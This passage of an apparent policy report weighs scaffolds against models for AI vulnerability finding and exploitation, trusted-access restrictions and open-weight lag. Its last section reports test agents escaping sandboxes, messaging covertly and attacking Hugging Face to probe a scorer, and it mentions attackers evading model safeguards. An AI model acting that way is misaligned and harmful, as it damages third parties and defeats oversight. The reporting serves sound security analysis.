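| Model | Isolated function: detected the flaw | Isolated function: cleared the patched code | Scanner on whole file: detected the flaw | Scanner on whole file: did not report the patched flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

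With the scanner, GPT-OSS-20b no longer raised its false alarm, but it missed one detection. This is only a rough measure of the scanner's effect, because the prompts and the amount of code also differed and there were only three runs.

Fort then scanned the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. This scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the tests together cost under $100. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of the bugs the scanner found, and its security team began investigating a 26-year-old memory error whose severity was still uncertain. These discoveries are better evidence than the repeated tests on Mythos's flaws, because nobody knew about these bugs beforehand. But Fort does not report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw, and he expects it to miss many of the subtler flaws that AISLE's commercial system has found.

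Others have tried to reproduce Mythos's discoveries. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security claims at least partial success on flaws in several programs. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, and at first both seemed to miss the known flaw. A single run is weak evidence of a model's ability when the model finds a flaw only some of the time.

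### Changing one thing at a time

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) offers the clearest comparison of scaffolds for finding flaws. It covers one type of flaw, a missing permission check that lets one user reach another user's data. Reviewers had confirmed 144 such flaws in four programs. Semgrep ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three scaffolds, and the model detected 6.5 times as many of the flaws in the best scaffold as in the worst.

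Semgrep concludes that the scaffold matters more than the model, but the difference between models was nearly as large as the difference between scaffolds. With a standard prompt and no special scaffold, DeepSeek V4 Flash found 6.7% of the flaws and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, 5.7 times as many. Semgrep sells a scaffold, although it kept that product out of its main rankings.

Mythos found only 20 of the 144 flaws, ranking 15th out of 17 by share detected. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, found slightly more, and a slightly higher share of its reports were correct. But Mythos ran only in Anthropic's own security scaffold, which looks for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored it by a different method, so its low ranking is weak evidence about the model itself.

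XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, ran the opposite experiment by putting different models into its own scaffold. The test, described in *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), used old versions of open-source web applications with known flaws. The system had 80 actions to find each flaw and prove that it could exploit it. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. If Opus 4.6 had missed 50 flaws out of 100, a 42% reduction would leave 29.

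XBOW's result shows that a better model can considerably improve a professional scaffold. Ziegler also estimated the cost of running each model, using Anthropic's indication that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model. For the same money, GPT-5.5 could work for longer than Mythos Preview and often got better results. A buyer without access to Mythos Preview could therefore make up for some of the loss with more computing, which is the inference gain that Goemans and colleagues describe.

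The Firefox results are harder to interpret because both the model and the scaffold changed. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* compares the 271 bugs with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found earlier in the year, but this twelvefold increase can't be credited to the model alone. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that its engineers built their own scaffold after fixing a set of flaws that Anthropic had sent them in February. They credit both better models and better techniques. They had already found many serious flaws by running Opus 4.6 in the new scaffold, and about 37 more of the security bugs Mozilla fixed in April were found by running models other than Mythos Preview in it.

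Mythos found much less in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to AISLE, it reported five problems, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so few easy flaws may have remained. But curl's developers have since confirmed 12 more vulnerabilities, and AISLE says it found more than one of them. These discoveries suggest that even the best model missed some flaws, unless developers introduced them after Mythos's search. AISLE has an interest in the comparison, and results from one small program cannot outweigh those from Firefox.

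The scaffolding argument is largely right about finding flaws. Restricting one model still leaves someone with a well-organised search process useful substitutes, especially for common types of memory error. But the substitutes are weaker than the restricted model. In the same scaffold, XBOW got better results from Mythos Preview than from Opus 4.6.

### An example of false alarms

A list of suspected flaws is useful only if somebody can tell which ones are real. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of which contains a flaw. A cheap model checks every function and has a 90% chance of detecting the flaw. If it raises a false alarm on half of the 999 sound functions, it produces about 500 false reports. A better model with the same detection rate but a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 10.

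Now add a checker that rejects 99% of the cheap model's false alarms. Only about five remain, which is fewer than the better model produced alone. The scaffold has replaced model quality. But the result depends on how good the checker is:

| Method in the example | Chance of reporting the real flaw | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 90% | About 500 | 0.2% |
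| Better model alone | 90% | About 10 | 8% |
| Cheap model, and a checker that rejects 99% of false alarms | 90% | About 5 | 15% |
| Cheap model, and a checker that rejects 60% of false alarms | 90% | About 200 | 0.4% |
| Cheap model, and a checker that rejects 99% of false alarms but also half of real flaws | 45% | About 5 | 8% |

Running the cheap model more often does not solve the problem. Suppose it has a 30% chance of finding the flaw and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on each sound function. If its runs are independent, ten runs raise the chance of finding the flaw to 97%, but they also produce false alarms on about 400 functions. In practice, runs aren't independent. Opus 4.6 flagged the wrong function in the OpenBSD file eight times in a row, and GPT-OSS-20b was wrong about the patched FreeBSD function in all three of its runs.

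The substitution also fails if only a strong model can do the checking. In the example, the cheap model would only halve the number of functions the strong model has to examine, from 1,000 to about 500. An attacker or defender without access to the strong model would be left with 500 unchecked reports. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the cheap model would pass on only about 50 functions. That would be a worthwhile saving, but checking those functions would still require a strong model.

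### Verifying that a flaw is real

A computer can check some flaws mechanically. If a suspected flaw would corrupt memory, the scaffold can run a test case and use standard tools to detect the corruption. Mozilla's engineers had earlier tried using GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 to read code without running it, but got too many false alarms for this to be practical. Mozilla's scaffold now uses this kind of check. It can create and run tests, and it dismissed claims that it could not reproduce.

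Mechanical checking still depends partly on the model, because the model has to write a test that triggers the flaw. Some Firefox flaws appeared only after a long sequence of unusual events. A weak model might correctly suspect such a flaw but fail to write the test, and the scaffold would then discard a real discovery. Mozilla reports that better models improved the search, the tests and the explanations at the same time.

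Other flaws do not crash the program. The permission flaws that Semgrep studied, for example, let it show data to the wrong person. A checker has to know who was supposed to see the data, and this may depend on a company's policy rather than its code. A scaffold can supply that information if somebody has written it down. Otherwise, verification needs a capable model or a person who knows the business.

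Ziegler's results show that a scaffold can also help by giving the model access to a running website. The flaws in XBOW's benchmark are visible in the source code, but taking away access to the running website hurt results more than taking away the code. With that access, the model can test how the site responds instead of only reasoning about how it should. Reading the code may not be enough to find flaws that come from how a company has configured its software, however good the model is.

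A model that is good at finding flaws is not necessarily good at judging safety. XBOW also asked models whether particular commands were safe to run against a customer's website. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Haiku's score is hard to compare with the others because XBOW had tuned the prompts for it. But Mythos Preview also did worse than Opus 4.6, apparently because it applied the safety rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their purpose.

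Fort's FreeBSD scan shows that a cheap scaffold can leave much of the checking undone. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived its automatic review, so Fort ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 or 40 more closely with the help of coding assistants. That was a manageable amount of work for an entire kernel, and it turned up real flaws. But nobody knows how many more were further down the list or had already been rejected.

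Strong models produce false alarms too. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mythos Preview's findings were noisy and needed heavy validation. Tenable sells conventional security tools and recommends using them alongside AI. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's published examples are representative without knowing the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output.

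Scaffolds therefore do much of the verification when a test can settle the question and the model is good enough to write the test. But a cheap model with a simple checker is a poor substitute for a strong model or an expert when the answer depends on what the software's owner intended.

### Exploiting a flaw

In the April study, Fort asked models to reason about exploiting the FreeBSD flaw but did not have them build an exploit. Their general assessments were good. When Fort described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome, none proposed the same solution. Several suggested other solutions, but nobody tested them. Fort accepts that building exploits may depend more on frontier models than finding flaws does, and argues that defenders need to build exploits less often.

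Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured exploitation directly. They tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs contained in web pages. Every model got the same tools, the patch that had fixed the flaw and up to 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and an action. A program checked 16 steps on the way from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. One of these steps is to get past V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from a flaw. Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts per flaw and counted the best result:

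| Model | Flaws triggered | Some control gained inside the sandbox | Sandbox passed | Attacker's code run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the other four models got past the sandbox either. With the same scaffold, the gap between Mythos Preview and the public models is modest for triggering flaws but very large for exploiting them.

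Lee and Brumley also tried changing the scaffold. One version gave the models automatic coaching, such as prompts to continue when they stopped early. GPT-5.5 then gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws, down from 18. In another version, GPT-5.5 worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and completed one exploit, while the average cost per run fell from $51 to $10. Moving GPT-5.5 to Codex thus added one complete exploit, whereas switching to Mythos Preview in the original scaffold added 18.

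They doubted that a larger budget would help the public models much, because most stalled runs ended before the 300-turn limit. But a model that stops early leaves turns unused whether or not it could have made further progress.

In November 2026, Kang, Gwon and Park investigated what happens when models keep going in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*. They ran two newer open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on the same benchmark and allowed up to 2,000 turns. In the ordinary scaffold, more than 90% of runs ended because the model stopped on its own. The researchers built another scaffold that restarted a model from a summary of its work when it repeatedly gave up. If the model had called a goal impossible, the summary had to describe it as not yet achieved.

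In tests on 21 of the flaws, MiMo managed to run its own code on none with the ordinary scaffold and on five with the new one. DeepSeek went from none to two. MiMo's average score, based on how many of the 16 steps it completed, rose from 32.4% to 67.0%. On the same flaws, GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% and Mythos Preview 91.1%, both within 300 turns. The new scaffold thus raised an open-weight model's score above that of GPT-5.5, a closed model that had led the public models in the spring, though MiMo was allowed many more turns.

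Kang and colleagues chose these 21 flaws because Mythos Preview had already exploited them. That favours Mythos Preview in the comparison, but it also leaves out the hardest flaws, on which persistence helped less. When the researchers simply made DeepSeek continue after it stopped, it completed an average of 2.44 more steps on the 21 flaws and only 1.20 on the other 20. Its average gain also fell from 1.57 steps between turns 101 and 200 to 0.04 between turns 501 and 600.

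The reason the new scaffold worked is less clear. When the researchers removed the restarts but kept the rule about "impossible" goals, DeepSeek did worse than it had with ordinary summaries. Either the rule helps only when combined with restarts, or the results vary a good deal by chance. The total improvement over the ordinary scaffold is much larger than this uncertainty, so the finding that models had stopped too soon is better supported than any explanation of why the new scaffold worked.

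Even with so many turns, a run of MiMo in the new scaffold cost $14.56 on average, while Lee and Brumley's runs of Mythos Preview had cost about $204 each across all 41 flaws. The sets of flaws and the budgets differed, but an attacker with little money could afford many of the cheaper runs.

Both studies cover known flaws in one program, and the models had the patch to guide them. The exploits only had to work on a single version of V8 in a laboratory. An attacker would also have to make them work on other people's machines and avoid detection. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities, but this is the developer's own account and does not compare scaffolds.

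Attacking a network takes many steps after the initial break-in. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on its own, though the Institute had also found it unreliable against hardened networks. Agents also seem to get further through multi-step attacks when they have more computing, according to a 2026 study by Folkerts and others cited by Kang and colleagues. These results show what a model can do with a given budget and set of tools, but they do not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

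The evidence on exploitation therefore supports model-level rules more strongly than the evidence on finding flaws does. In spring 2026, restricting Mythos Preview withheld an ability that no public model had shown in Lee and Brumley's tests, apart from one exploit by GPT-5.5. By November, a specialised scaffold had given MiMo, an open-weight model, part of that ability. A regulator who tested MiMo only in the ordinary scaffold would have concluded that it could not run an attacker's code on any of the 21 flaws, when it could do so on at least five with the specialised scaffold.

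## Whether restricting models slows attackers more than defenders

The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore gained some time. Whether that time improved security depends on what attackers could do without the model, what the chosen defenders did with it, and what other defenders could have fixed with access.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a new model can find and exploit 1,000 flaws in widely used software. If its developer releases it to everyone, attackers and defenders can start using it on the same day. Defenders fix 100 flaws a month, so they finish in ten months. A simple measure of the danger is the flaw-month, meaning one flaw that attackers can exploit for one month. An average of 500 unfixed flaws over ten months makes 5,000 flaw-months.

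Suppose instead that the developer gives the model only to selected defenders for five months, until an open-weight model catches up. With fewer people searching, defenders fix only 60 flaws a month during the restriction. Attackers then start with 700 flaws instead of 1,000, and defenders fix these in seven months. The total falls to 2,450 flaw-months, about half the earlier total.

That result assumes that attackers could exploit none of the flaws with other tools during the restriction. If they could, the total rises:

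| Case in the example | First five months | Afterwards | Total flaw-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 3,750 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Restriction; other tools exploit none of the flaws | 0 | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| Restriction; other tools exploit 60% of them | 2,550 | 2,450 | 5,000 |
| Restriction; other tools exploit all of them | 4,250 | 2,450 | 6,700 |

The restriction reduces danger if attackers' other tools work on fewer than 60% of the flaws, and increases it if they work on more. If the selected defenders fixed only 20 flaws a month, the break-even point would drop from 60% to 20%. A developer that admits few defenders therefore needs a model much further ahead of attackers' other tools for the restriction to reduce danger. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out the time users take to install patches.

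### How far open-weight models trail

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI says the lag gives defenders who can use the best closed models time to prepare.

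The estimate comes from two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

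The lag does not reflect differences in price. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was the weakest, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

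| Date | Who made the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI, in internal tests | 6–10 months |
| June 2026 | Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official | 5–7 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, mainly from GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| After GLM-5.3's release in August 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, citing AISI | 4–6 months |

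Strait's figure comes from *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026), and Epoch AI's comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). The 2026 estimates overlap and use different tests, so they don't show that the lag is still shrinking.

A lag measured in months can hide a very large gap in one skill. AISI and CAISI, the American testing body, examined Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's test of browser flaws, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models produced complete exploits for 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 produced none. The gap was smaller in the 32-step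 network attack, where Kimi K3 finished one run in ten and the strongest publicly available closed model finished six or seven.

These results put attackers' substitutes well below the worked example's break-even point for the hardest exploits in July. The substitutes were much closer to break-even for finding flaws, where cheap models in a good scaffold had already done well.

The gap narrowed again the next month, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic had an interest in these findings because it competes with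 Z.ai and had justified restricting Mythos Preview by predicting that such a model would soon arrive.

Barry's estimate suggests a longer lag. If the six to seven months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model was at about the level of closed models in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders outside Anthropic had a head start of four to five months if the company is right, and longer if Barry's index is more accurate.

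Neither figure measures the delay caused by the restriction itself. Without the restriction, Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview in April with the safeguards it had then. Attackers could have used the model, but it would have refused some of their requests, and Anthropic could have closed their accounts. The restriction denied them only the help they could have got despite those safeguards, which Anthropic considered inadequate.

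Restricting a closed model could also slow its open-weight rivals. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this would explain why Kimi K3 was so much better at general tasks than at exploits, since Anthropic's safeguards block advanced offensive requests and the copied answers would therefore include few examples of such work. This explanation is conjecture, and it depends on Kratsios's accusation being true.

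The same question will arise with stronger models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on a simulated network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error had given the models more internal access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off their safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network.

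Peter Haigh, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), responded in its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber capability during 2027. He also thinks the newest models could possibly, and perhaps probably, already break into some British company networks on their own. Organisations with weak security therefore have at most a few months before attackers can run such a model on private hardware.

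### What attackers have done with weaker models

Some attackers don't need the best model. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a Chinese-linked espionage group that used AI agents running mostly on DeepSeek, together with a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, starting on 17 October. A person chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions, while the agents planned the work and issued the commands.

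CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active inside nine of these organisations. It told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that count includes cases in which the company had only moderate confidence. The clearest change was in speed. A CrowdStrike executive said that intruders typing by hand rarely issue more than 40 commands an hour, while this system could exceed 1,500.

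The agents used familiar techniques. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent keys from a 2022 data export that the victim had probably never replaced. Restricting Mythos Preview did nothing to prevent this kind of intrusion, which depended more on persistence and old keys than on skill at writing exploits. Replacing the keys would have blocked that route whichever model the group used.

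Evidence from Taiwan's TeamT5, which tracks hacking groups, suggests that safeguards affect which model attackers choose. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, told reporters that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has "very low cyber guardrails", according to NDTV. Li said hackers also want Western models but must work much harder to get past their safeguards. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes one such case, in which Western services refused a hacker's requests for help with cyberattacks. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it adds little to Li's account.

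Other attackers made the extra effort. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED report on four groups that mostly used Claude between May and August, often by claiming their work was authorised security testing.

These cases partly support the claim that restrictions push attackers towards models nobody monitors. DeepSeek both publishes its models and sells access to them, so a hacker who uses DeepSeek may not be running a private copy, but American developers cannot cut off access in either case. The cases don't show that switching models made attacks worse. An attacker who moves from Claude to DeepSeek loses some capability and escapes monitoring that had failed to stop several groups. The lost capability may not matter for a routine intrusion, but it could determine whether a new browser exploit works.

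CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Better detection could explain part of the increase. Most of the damage AI agents now do may come from ordinary intrusions carried out faster, and limiting the most advanced models can do little to prevent those.

### Chinese developers reduce their models' cyber skills

Restrictions on American models achieve less if Chinese developers publish the weights of equivalent models a few months later. In October 2026, some of those developers also began to hold back models after China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI attack tools.

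Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the data and practice tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept the general coding material. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own cyber test, while a similar version trained without these measures scored 90.5%. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' cyber skills without reversing it. No independent party had verified these scores.

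In November, Bloomberg journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen flagship, which belongs to one of the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. In August, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 after reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems.

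Filtering material out of a model's training data probably lasts longer than teaching the model to refuse, because someone with the weights would have to teach it the missing skills rather than just undo its refusals. Teaching those skills may not be very hard, since the model can still write and debug code. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, called filtering a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

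If this restraint continues, the lag could grow, and temporarily restricting a closed model would give defenders more time. But defenders who rely on open weights would have weaker tools. Earlier models are still available, and Ding and Anderson do not list DeepSeek, whose models hackers used in October, among the companies that cut back.

### How trusted access works and who is left out

Developers can try to slow attackers without slowing defenders by giving a model's full cyber capability only to people they have vetted. Researchers who developed this idea in 2025 call it differential access. They object that developers usually base access decisions on how criminals might misuse a capability, without considering which defenders need it.

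One proposal describes three levels of control. For modest capabilities, the developer opens access to everyone and may pay important defenders to adopt the tool. For riskier ones, it manages access by checking identities, giving different users different functions and monitoring what they do. For the most dangerous, it denies access by default and admits only a few users. Under the proposal, some defenders should have the model even at the strictest level, because attackers may steal or build one, or use an open-weight model that is slightly less capable. If no defender has comparable tools when that happens, organisations will be exposed to flaws they had no means of finding.

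The developer then chooses which defenders get access by how much other people depend on their security and how safely they could use the model. A company whose software runs on millions of machines does well on both criteria. Many people depend on a rural hospital, but it may have nobody who can run the model or protect the account from thieves. A small business does badly on both criteria and would have to wait for access.

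Project Glasswing broadly followed this pattern. It was efficient in one respect, because a fix by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects people who never use the model. But a hospital's exposure also depends on its own old equipment and badly configured accounts, which Microsoft will not look for.

Access has since widened to more vetted users. Cuéllar, Anthropic's global affairs chief, called Glasswing an "initial effort" on 3 December and described the company's cyber verification programme as a better approach, Rediff reports. Cuéllar said Anthropic tries to answer applications quickly while weighing a model's value for defence against the risk of misuse. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June was a similar but much shorter arrangement.

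Some public bodies have benefited from early access. In *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026), Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, says the British government has used frontier models to find vulnerabilities that would once have taken "weeks or months" to discover. However, a national government with its own cyber agency is an easy applicant to approve.

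Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security vendor AISLE, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that large companies can make up for a missing tool by hiring people, while small firms and public institutions cannot. Much of the software that everyone else depends on also comes from very small teams. Baloo accepts that restrictions can slow the spread of dangerous skills and raise attackers' costs, particularly for people who lack expertise. But she thinks they hinder security teams more, because judging how urgently to fix a flaw takes the same skill as writing an exploit.

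Baloo's test is whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers. The American government applies a similar test when it finds a vulnerability and must decide whether to disclose it or keep it for spying. By this test, restriction could be justified during the first months but not later.

The proposal for differential access suggests that if open-weight models already match a closed model, its developer may do better to give as many defenders as possible access to it. By Anthropic's account, open-weight models had reached capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's by 29 September. A week later, the company announced its programme for security professionals. By then, denying honest defenders access to Mythos Preview gave much less protection than it had in April.

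### When commercial models refused a defender

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open-weight models, investigated an intrusion by an OpenAI model that was under test. It first tried Western commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then completed the work with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included technology companies, recounts the episode in an opinion article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

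This is direct evidence that a safeguard can obstruct a defender in an emergency. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, though it was good enough in this case. The company knows open-weight models better than almost anyone and had the hardware and staff to run one, whereas a hospital in the same position would probably have had no substitute.

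The refusals came from the developers' own safeguards, not from any law, and they applied to one kind of request rather than to everything Hugging Face asked. A verified account with fuller permissions might have solved the problem, but the company would have needed it before the intrusion, because it is hard to apply for one during an attack. A trusted access programme meant to help in emergencies therefore has to enrol organisations in advance, including many that will never need it.

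Williamson concludes more broadly that policymakers should ask only whether defenders have capable models, because he assumes that sophisticated attackers will eventually have them and will ignore any rules about them. In his view, restrictions at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders behind. He would therefore avoid both new laws that delay model releases and protectionism against Chinese open-weight models.

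Williamson's argument that attackers will eventually catch up is strong against restrictions that last for years, but weak against a restriction of a few months during which defenders repair important software. Supporters of a temporary restriction also expect attackers to catch up, and the policy is meant to give defenders time before that happens. However, Hugging Face's experience shows that general refusals during that period can hurt people who have not had time to prove who they are.

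Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, is more optimistic about open weights, arguing that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a reply from Papadatos, director of the safety organisation SaferAI, who calls this overstated. A hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's claim fits software companies that can send a fix to every customer at once, but Papadatos's objection applies to customers who are slow to install it.

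The same article reports that the White House's voluntary framework does not yet cover open-weight models. A review that delays only closed models could hold back a bank's security team while attackers use the latest open-weight models. The bank could use those models too, but it would lose the advantage that AISI's preparation time is supposed to provide.

### From finding flaws to closing them

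Defenders gain from a head start only if they repair what they find. Fasano and colleagues write that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but in April maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of Mythos Preview's early findings. Judging the restriction requires knowing how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities users were protected against by August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

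Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are encouraging, but Mozilla has many engineers and can update browsers automatically. Small projects have less capacity. Baloo says AI-generated vulnerability reports have overwhelmed volunteers and that the maintainer of curl announced a month-long break from reviewing them.

Fixing a flaw can temporarily create a new danger. Firefox's developers publish code changes before the updated browser reaches users, and an attacker can study a change to find the flaw it fixes. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), published by Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such changes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim.

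The head start must therefore be long enough for somebody to confirm a flaw, write a fix, release it and get users to install it. This may take a few weeks for a browser, but it may never happen for hospital equipment whose maker has gone out of business. Haigh advises organisations to patch within hours and to take systems off the internet if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them. That advice also suits organisations with no access to a restricted model.

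Several of the quantities in the worked example have not been measured. AISI's tests compare models working alone, and its December study did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The number of attacks that Anthropic's restriction prevented is even harder to establish, because attacks that never happened leave no record. A count of what Glasswing's partners found also does not show what excluded defenders would have found and fixed.

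A developer could measure how much waiting for access slows defenders. If more organisations apply for trusted access than it can vet at once, it could admit equally qualified applicants in random order and compare how quickly those admitted early and those still waiting fix serious flaws. A large difference would mean that waiting slows repairs and that the developer should vet applicants faster. If there was hardly any difference, the main constraint would probably be a shortage of staff to repair software, which wider access to the model would do little to relieve.

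## What incidents during testing show about models and containment

Vetting customers protects only against people who want to break into computers. In several tests in 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI ran these tests without safeguards that developers normally put on models for the public.

### The attack on Hugging Face

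In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) without internet access, but all of them could install software from a shared internal service that was connected to the internet.

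Agents exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet and used it to leave messages for one another. This began during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity late that month. When the service broke down in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber tests, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access and set up a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

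METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

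Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but their written reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to check how they did it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

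The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible when it disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

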